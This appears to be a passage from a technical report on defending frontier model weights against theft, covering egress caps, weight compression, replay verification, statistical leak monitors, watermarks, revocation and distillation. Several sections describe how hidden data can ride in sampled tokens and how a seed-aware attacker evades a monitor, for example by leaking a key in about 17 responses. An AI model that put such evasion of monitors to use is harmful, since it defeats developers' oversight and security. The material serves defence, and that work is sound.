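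The results depend heavily on *p*, the daily chance of detection, which is a guess. If *p* were 1%, the compressed text theft would succeed only 15% of the time instead of 83%. The compressed image theft would still succeed 96% of the time because it takes only four days. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that *p* should rise with the attacker's activity, but their model gives 200,000 fake accounts the same chance of detection as 200.

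### How far the weights compress

Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to run fast and work well. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training, so Brown and colleagues tested how much damage such training can undo.

The main test used Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model that stores each of its 1.5 billion parameters in 16 bits. The model was compressed, retrained on 1 billion tokens (about 0.01% of the original training data), and then scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. A repeat of the test on Qwen2-7B used only 50 million tokens of retraining.

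| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 |

At 1.15 bits per parameter, the smaller model is a fourteenth of its original size and scores only 1.6 points lower on the exam. Retraining alone can't explain this, since a model with random weights scored no better than chance after the same training. But the compressed model also became worse at predicting ordinary web text, which the exam score doesn't show. The typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about a third.

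The larger model lost much more, probably because it received a twentieth as much retraining, though nobody has tested it with more. At the two milder settings, the method did about as well as an existing one designed for running models efficiently.

The 188-day figure assumes half a bit per parameter, which is slightly more compression than any of these tests used. At 1.15 bits, where the small model stayed nearly intact, the text theft would take 431 days and succeed 65% of the time.

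Nobody has published such a test at frontier scale. Brown and colleagues found that larger models seem easier to compress, and that Llama-3-70B kept a very low error at 0.1 bits per parameter, 160 times smaller than the original. However, they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't run the compressed model, so the result doesn't show that it could still answer questions. A developer choosing a cap should probably assume at least a 14-fold reduction and treat reductions beyond 32-fold as possible.

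Brown and colleagues also tried to make the weights harder to steal in pieces. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress, which would add less than three weeks to the 188 days. Another defence regularly changes the weights into a different but equivalent form, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker can largely undo this by converting every piece to a standard form, although recovering a whole model this way proved much harder than recovering one layer. Brown and colleagues were more optimistic about watermarks, which help trace a copy after it has been stolen.

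### Replaying responses on a trusted server

The developer can also reduce s, the share of the output that can carry hidden data. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting number called the seed. A second server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens. If the first server has changed some of them to hide data, the two outputs will differ.

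Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, turned this into a defence:

1. A gateway outside the model server logs every prompt, response and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks responses at random and recalculates which token the seed should have produced at each position.
3. The trusted server scores how plausible each token in the response is, and passes suspicious cases to the security team.

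The check takes less computing time than producing the response did, because the trusted server already has the full text and can process all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one.

Honest servers don't match perfectly either. Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. The verifier therefore has to accept more than one token at some positions, and an attacker can hide data in the choice between them. A position can carry at most one bit if two tokens are acceptable, and nothing if only one is. In the tests by Rinberg and colleagues, rounding left more than one acceptable token at only about 2% of positions.

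For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, they calculated that an attacker could hide data in less than 0.5% of the output's information while the check wrongly flagged less than 1% of honest tokens. This would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one. The 0.5% figure is an upper bound for any attacker who avoids triggering the check, whatever their method.

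*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts the remaining capacity at about 0.1 bits per token in the worst case. At four tokens for every three words, the 200,000 accounts in the example receive 1.33 billion tokens a day. The compressed theft would then take more than 18 years instead of 188 days:

9 × 10¹¹ bits ÷ (1.33 × 10⁹ tokens × 0.1 bits) ≈ 6,750 days

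By then the model would be worthless. Rinberg and colleagues similarly distinguish leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks that take days or weeks, and leaks so slow that newer models overtake the stolen one. A cap can slow the fastest leaks so that they take days or weeks, and replay can slow them further, until newer models overtake the stolen one.

These guarantees hold only if the verifier is trustworthy and the logs are complete. The attacker also must not be able to predict which responses the verifier will check, or to send data another way, such as by varying the delay between messages. The verifier needs its own copy of the weights, which is one more copy to protect, but the verifier can be much more isolated than the servers that answer customers because it only has to send out alarms.

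Removing the rounding differences would close most of the remaining gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* notes that inference can already be identical to the last bit if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together are the same. The developer would have to record those conditions and reproduce them during the check, which is harder on a busy service that constantly regroups its requests.

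### Evidence that builds up over many responses

A patient attacker may change so few tokens that no single response looks suspicious. Looking at many responses together can expose the pattern, but a monitor that runs for years will eventually raise a false alarm unless it corrects for repeated testing. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) designed a test for this situation in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*.

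The test looks for mismatches where the two leading tokens were not close to a tie, since rounding rarely causes those. The developer first measures how often honest responses contain such a mismatch. The monitor then keeps a running score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by a number above 1 for each response with such a mismatch, and by a number below 1 for each response without one.

Suppose that 10% of honest responses contain a suspicious mismatch, and that the two multipliers are 2.8 and 0.8. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is:

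0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

The score therefore does not tend to grow. If an attack raises the share of suspicious responses to half, each pair of responses multiplies the score by 2.8 × 0.8 = 2.24, and the score passes 200 after about 13 responses. The real monitor adjusts its multipliers as it goes. It averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "close to a tie", and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

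Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The weaker attacker didn't know the seed, so it couldn't tell which changes would look innocent. The monitor caught this attacker in every trial, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model, and never raised a false alarm on honest traffic.

The stronger attacker knew the seed and made changes only where rounding could have caused them. Results against this attacker varied by model. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught every attack that leaked 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none that leaked 0.030 bits per token, even after 250 responses. Qwen3-30B-A3B produces more large mismatches in honest use, which makes the attacker's changes harder to detect. Both models that were hard to protect have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which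 only part of the network handles each token, but four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

An attacker who stays at 0.03 bits per token pays for it in time. The compressed copy of the example model is 9 × 10¹¹ bits:

9 × 10¹¹ bits ÷ 0.03 bits per token = 3 × 10¹³ tokens

At 1.33 billion tokens a day, an attacker would need more than 60 years to collect these 30 trillion tokens. An attacker who could read every response to all 100 million users would need only 45 days, so the limit on fake accounts still matters.

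The channel's low rate offers almost no protection for a key. A 32-byte key is 256 bits, which takes about 8,500 tokens to leak, or 17 responses of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets can still get out.

The false-alarm guarantee also requires the developer to measure honest behaviour before any attack begins, and the mix of prompts to stay the same afterwards. A change in what customers ask could therefore cause false alarms. The developer should repeat the measurement after every change to the model or its software, and must use a server known to be clean each time.

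### Compressing the answers

A cap can be lower if the legitimate output is smaller, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's text can shrink a great deal. The method puts a copy of a small language model at each end of the connection. Both copies predict the next token, and the sender transmits only enough information to correct the prediction, so likely tokens take up almost no space.

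On real chatbot conversations, this compression reduced the text to 18% of its size, counting about 17 bits for each uncompressed token. Adapting the small model to topics such as programming or fiction reduced it to 9% or 10%. In both cases, the receiver gets exactly the same words. If the large model may first rewrite its answer more briefly, the text shrinks to about 3% to 4% of its original size. Accuracy on mathematics and programming problems hardly changed when the researchers picked the most compressible answers, but they didn't test whether the answers were still as clear or complete.

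For the example service with 100 million users, the effect on the cap would be large:

| Form of the output | Output per day | Time to send the full model | Time to send a copy at 1/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 3 terabytes | 1.2 days | 54 minutes |
| Compressed to 10% | 140 gigabytes | 26 days | 19 hours |
| Rewritten and compressed to 3% | 42 gigabytes | 86 days | 2.7 days |

These times assume that the attacker fills the whole connection. Tighter caps are clearly worth having, but the attacker can also compress the weights, and the last column shows how much of the gain is lost as a result. The cap still works best for giving monitoring and replay enough time.

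The method requires both copies of the small model to calculate exactly the same probabilities. The rounding differences that complicate replay could garble the rest of a message, so the developer would need carefully matched software at both ends.

For the most dangerous models, Rinberg and colleagues propose letting out even less data. A less capable model outside the boundary writes the answer and asks the strong model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits leave the boundary per answer. If each of the 100 million users made ten requests a day, 1.25 gigabytes would leave daily, and a compressed copy of the weights would take 90 days to get out.

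Much of the strong model's ability might not reach the user. With ten answers from Anthropic's Opus model, the smaller Haiku solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had first failed and Opus could solve, depending on the test. But Haiku often did almost as well when it answered its own questions. On a set of programming tasks, it solved 36.4% of these problems with its own answers and 37.9% with Opus's. Opus also had the correct solutions, which it wouldn't have in real use.

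### A cap that also blocks migration

A compressed copy of the example model is 112.5 gigabytes. To make even that copy take a year to get out, a developer would have to cap outbound data at about 308 megabytes a day, roughly half the speed of a dial-up modem. That might be enough for a research group's results, but with text compressed to 10% of its original size, it would serve only about 220,000 of the 100 million users.

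At the same speed, moving the full model to another site would take 32 years. The cap slows an approved migration as much as a theft, because both send the same data in the same direction. The developer could raise the cap for an hour when a transfer is due, but anyone who could trigger or imitate that procedure would also get an hour at the higher limit. For this reason, large transfers under the SL5 standard go on encrypted physical media.

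The developer could instead keep an encrypted copy of the weights outside the capped area, as is usual with key release, so that only the data key has to pass through the cap. But then the size of the weights no longer protects them, because a thief who already has the ciphertext needs only the 32-byte key, which can leave in 17 responses without triggering the monitor.

A developer that relies on an egress limit therefore has to apply that limit to the encrypted weights too, at every site, and track the backups as carefully as the key.

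## Copies that escape: revocation, tracing and imitation through outputs

An egress limit delays theft, but a patient thief may still get a complete copy of the weights out. Keys get stolen too, so designers of credential systems plan to make stolen keys useless.

### Cancelling a stolen credential

A stolen subscriber key is useless to a thief once the phone network stops accepting it. Because a key is only a random number, the operator can issue the customer an equally good replacement at almost no cost.

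Shepherd and colleagues describe a revocation procedure alongside their migration protocol in *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments*. The procedure is for revoking credentials that have reached the end of their planned life, that a software flaw may have exposed, or that belong to a retired device.

1. The service manager and the device's enclave attest to each other and open an encrypted channel.
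2. The manager asks which credentials the enclave is using. The enclave unseals them and sends them.
3. The manager opens a second attested channel, to a revocation authority that keeps the master list.
4. The authority compares the credentials with its list and tells the manager which ones to revoke.
5. The manager orders the enclave to delete those credentials. The enclave does so and acknowledges.

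Step 2 gives the manager the credentials themselves, which the migration protocol avoids. Anyone adapting the procedure should send serial numbers or hashes instead.

The authority can list either the revoked credentials or the permitted ones. A list of permitted credentials is stricter because it also excludes credentials that everyone has forgotten. Either list can take up little storage. Shepherd and colleagues cite a smart-card scheme that stores about two million revocations in 4 to 8 megabytes.

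A malicious device can ignore the order in step 5, but the revocation can still succeed because anyone who is offered the stolen copy can check the list and refuse it.

### Withdrawing the key to stolen weights

Stolen weights run on the thief's own hardware, so they work without anyone else having to accept them. The developer also can't make the theft harmless by issuing a replacement, because training a new model is expensive and the stolen one remains just as capable.

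The developer can still withdraw the data key, by refusing to release it again. The effect depends on who has the copy:

| Copy of the weights | If the developer withdraws the key | If it also uses one-hour licences |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file whose holder never had the key | Stays unreadable | No further effect |
| Approved machine that restarts | Can't load the model again | No further effect |
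| Approved machine that keeps running | Carries on | Erases the weights within an hour |
| Encrypted file plus a stolen data key | Thief can still decrypt it | No effect |
| Plaintext weights on a thief's hardware | Thief can still run them | No effect |

Withdrawing the key only stops machines that follow the developer's rules from loading the model in future. Expiry dates and renewable licences, like the leases that limit the number of live copies, also stop those machines from continuing to run a model they have already loaded.

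An expiry date needs a trusted clock but no connection, so it suits a machine on an isolated network. However, the developer can't bring the date forward if something goes wrong. With a renewable licence, the developer can end the permission early by refusing the next renewal, but the machine has to stay in contact. On a network as isolated as the one at Los Alamos, staff could instead carry in a signed renewal every month.

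Shorter licences make revocation take effect sooner, but they also make the service less tolerant of outages. If machines have a 24-hour licence and renew it after 12 hours, the server that signs renewals can be down for 12 hours without interrupting the service, but a replica that the developer wants to stop could run for up to another 24 hours. With a one-hour licence renewed after 30 minutes, the server can be down for 30 minutes and the replica could run for up to another hour.

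These measures are most useful against neglect. A machine that nobody wiped at the end of a contract will erase its own weights, and so will one still running an outdated version of the model. Expiry also helps against an attacker who controls a machine but has not yet broken its hardware protection, because after the deadline the machine has no weights left to steal. It doesn't help once the attacker has the plaintext weights, because the licence check is in the serving program and the attacker can run the weights in a different one.

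### Marking copies to trace a theft

If the developer can't revoke a stolen copy, it can still try to trace where the copy came from. The weights ordinarily don't help, because all replicas of a model are bit-for-bit identical. The replicas that the 2007 protocol produces if the source keeps its keys are likewise indistinguishable.

Brown and colleagues tested a forensic watermark, a hidden label that records where and when a copy originated. The label has 128 bits, and an error-correcting code adds 64 check bits so that the label can still be read if a few bits are wrong. They put it in one layer of a language model, assuming that other layers would behave similarly.

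The method spreads the label over many randomly chosen weights. A simplified version with one bit shows why this works. Suppose that the weights in the layer typically differ from zero by an amount σ, and that the developer marks 10,000 of them. It moves each one up or down, in a secret pattern, by:

6σ ÷ √10,000 = 0.06σ

No single shift is noticeable. To read the bit, the developer adds up the 10,000 weights, first reversing the sign of those that the pattern moves down. The shifts are now all positive and add up to 600σ, while the weights' original values mostly cancel out, leaving about 100σ. To store a 0 instead of a 1, the developer reverses the whole pattern, which makes the total negative.

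Brown and colleagues also designed the mark to survive further training. They calculated the direction in which a batch of training text would push the weights, and removed the part of the mark that lay along it. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one accelerator. After they fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the code corrected them all, so the full label was still readable.

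They did not test deliberate removal, and training on 1.2 million tokens is a weak test of whether the mark survives even ordinary training. Their own recipe for compressing weights, which a thief could follow, involves retraining the model on a billion tokens, over 800 times as many. Compression also discards small differences between weights, and the mark consists of such differences. A thief could also reorder the neurons in the marked layer, which moves the marked weights without changing the model's answers. The developer could probably undo the reordering by comparing the layer with its original.

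If each facility's copy of the weights carried a different label, the developer could trace a leaked copy to its site. The developer should add the label before encrypting the weights. If the enclave added it while loading the model, all sites could share one encrypted file, but a thief who stole the data key could decrypt that file and get an unmarked copy. Labeling before encryption requires a separate encrypted file for each site. Different labels also complicate the replay check on a trusted server. The server needs the same marked copy as the site it is checking, because slightly different weights can change which token the model picks.

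A thief with copies from two sites can subtract one from the other and see exactly where they differ. Averaging the two copies would weaken both marks.

The label identifies the copy but not the thief. If a copy with a cloud provider's label turns up, the thief might be an employee of the provider or a hacker who broke in. Even so, the developer would know which site to investigate and where to stop releasing keys, and might have evidence for a lawsuit. The prospect of being traced might also deter a provider's executives from approving a theft. But the developer can read the label only after the weights have been stolen, and only if it obtains the stolen file, which a thief who runs the model privately may never let out.

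### Learning about the weights from outputs

So far, the thief has needed the weights themselves. A model's customers can copy some of what it does without breaking into anything.

If a signature scheme is sound, an attacker can collect signatures on a million messages of their choice and still be unable to sign a new one. A model, however, can be imitated through its outputs, because a good answer to one question also helps a learner with similar questions.

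For a time, outputs even exposed some of the weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. This layer takes *h* numbers from the rest of the model, usually a few thousand, and multiplies them by a table of weights to score every token in the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 tokens.

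If a vocabulary has five tokens and *h* is 2, every list of five scores is a mixture of the same two patterns. Any third list is then a combination of two independent ones. An attacker can therefore learn *h* by collecting lists until each new one is a combination of those already collected. The same lists also give the table of weights, except that its columns are mixed together in an unknown way.

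Commercial providers didn't show customers all the scores, but OpenAI let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens and see the probabilities of the top five. Carlini and colleagues pushed four tokens at a time into the top five and compared them with a fifth, until they had worked out every token's score. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer, because the layers before it are not linear.

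OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of the attack. According to documentation cited in *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), by 2026 GPT-5 and Anthropic's models no longer gave customers token probabilities, while Gemini still gave the top 20. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2024 attack also fails once customers can't adjust the scores.

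Their own attack needs only the probability of each token the model picks and the model's response times. On 32 open models, they estimated *h* with an average error of 23%. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% on average. The attack needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost $1 million at $5 per million tokens, and it doesn't recover any of the weights.

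In *Beyond Attestation*, an internet draft from September, Das (2026) proposes stricter control over such data. Das argues that attestation shows what a machine is running, but not whether it should release particular data to a particular recipient. In Das's design, the machine calculates the data but holds it back until a protected check has approved the recipient, the type of data and the total released so far. That total has to survive a rollback, so an attacker who has reached a limit of 100 can't reset the count to 20 by restoring an old snapshot. Data leaving by any other route, such as a debugging port, has to pass the same check.

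The draft is one inventor's proposal, not a standard, and it expires in March 2027. The IETF's website has a patent disclosure for it, *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-frontier-model-extraction* (2026), under which implementers might have to pay royalties. The design could help against attacks like the one from 2024, but Das leaves ordinary answers unrestricted and accepts that customers allowed to collect them can also train on them.

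### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The term originally meant only training the student to match the teacher's full set of token probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that this is impossible through a commercial interface, which doesn't show enough of those probabilities. Developers instead send the teacher many prompts, keep the best answers and train the student to predict that text.

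Even a small number of a model's answers can be useful for training another model. A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used those to train an Alibaba model.

Other campaigns have been much larger. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Interconnects estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax, which accounted for nearly all the exchanges, might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. At about 4.5 bytes per token, that is 0.7 to 1.8 terabytes of text, up to half the size of the example model.

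The protections for weights don't prevent imitation through outputs. The weights stay in the enclave, and an egress limit has to let the answers through because they are the service's normal output. Replaying the answers on a trusted server would show nothing wrong, since the model did produce them.

The developer can revoke a distiller's accounts, which are ordinary credentials, but the distiller keeps the answers it has collected and can open new accounts. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customer requests. Developers also try to hide the model's reasoning, which is especially useful for training. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) showed that outsiders could recover some of it, though the providers have since blocked the published attacks.

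### The September 2026 advisory

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. The companies allegedly spread their requests over several cloud providers and resellers, and switched automatically when one route was blocked.

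The agencies recommend that American developers watch for suspicious accounts and usage patterns, share what they find with other companies, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reads this as asking developers to treat outputs as a route for theft, and notes that the user would not be told about the changes. A developer could mistake an honest customer for a distiller and give them worse answers. Distillers may also notice the changes, since the NSA, CISA and FBI report that distillers already test answers for such countermeasures.

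Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, so at least the dates must be wrong.

The larger dispute is about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, as AsiaOne reports. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, an analysis of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models.

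The main technical objection is that in the reinforcement-learning stage of training, a model learns from its own attempts, not from a teacher's answers. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from inside the AI company Zyphra, argues that the big gains come from this stage and that a teacher's answers mostly provide a good start. Its best evidence is that DeepSeek trained a working version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without example reasoning to start from, though less efficiently. Interconnects also questions whether distillation is crucial for Chinese companies, and notes that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were too few to matter much.

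Nearly everyone in this dispute has an interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China, while Zyphra itself trains on other models' outputs. Token counts don't measure how much a model improved. A proper test would train the same model twice, with and without the American models' answers. The evidence so far suggests that distillation saves time and money, but it doesn't show that Chinese progress would stop without it.

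### The original is still worth protecting

Even if customers can copy a model through its answers, guarding the weights is still useful, mainly because the imitation is usually worse. Brown and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that models distilled from queries alone typically do significantly worse than the models they imitate. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation but conceded that they couldn't replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The concession is fairly credible because it weakens the White House's own case.

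A distilled model can sometimes outperform its teacher. Interconnects describes a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was ahead of its larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. But Anthropic had full access to Opus, which an outside customer lacks.

| | Stolen weights | Distilled imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Identical to the original | Usually worse, and uneven across tasks |
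| Further work | None, apart from finding hardware | Many queries, then training a student |
| Can the developer interfere? | No, once the copy is out | Yes, by blocking accounts or changing answers |
| Does a watermark in the weights carry over? | Possibly | No, the student has its own weights |

The chance to interfere matters because an imitator has to come back for each new model. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Michael Kratsios, who wrote the White House memo, argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

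Stolen weights would also make distillation much more effective. A thief could query the model without limit, with no account for the developer to block, and could train a smaller model to match its full token probabilities, which is distillation in the original, narrower sense.

Custody matters most for unreleased models. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, so they would have to steal its weights or its stored outputs.
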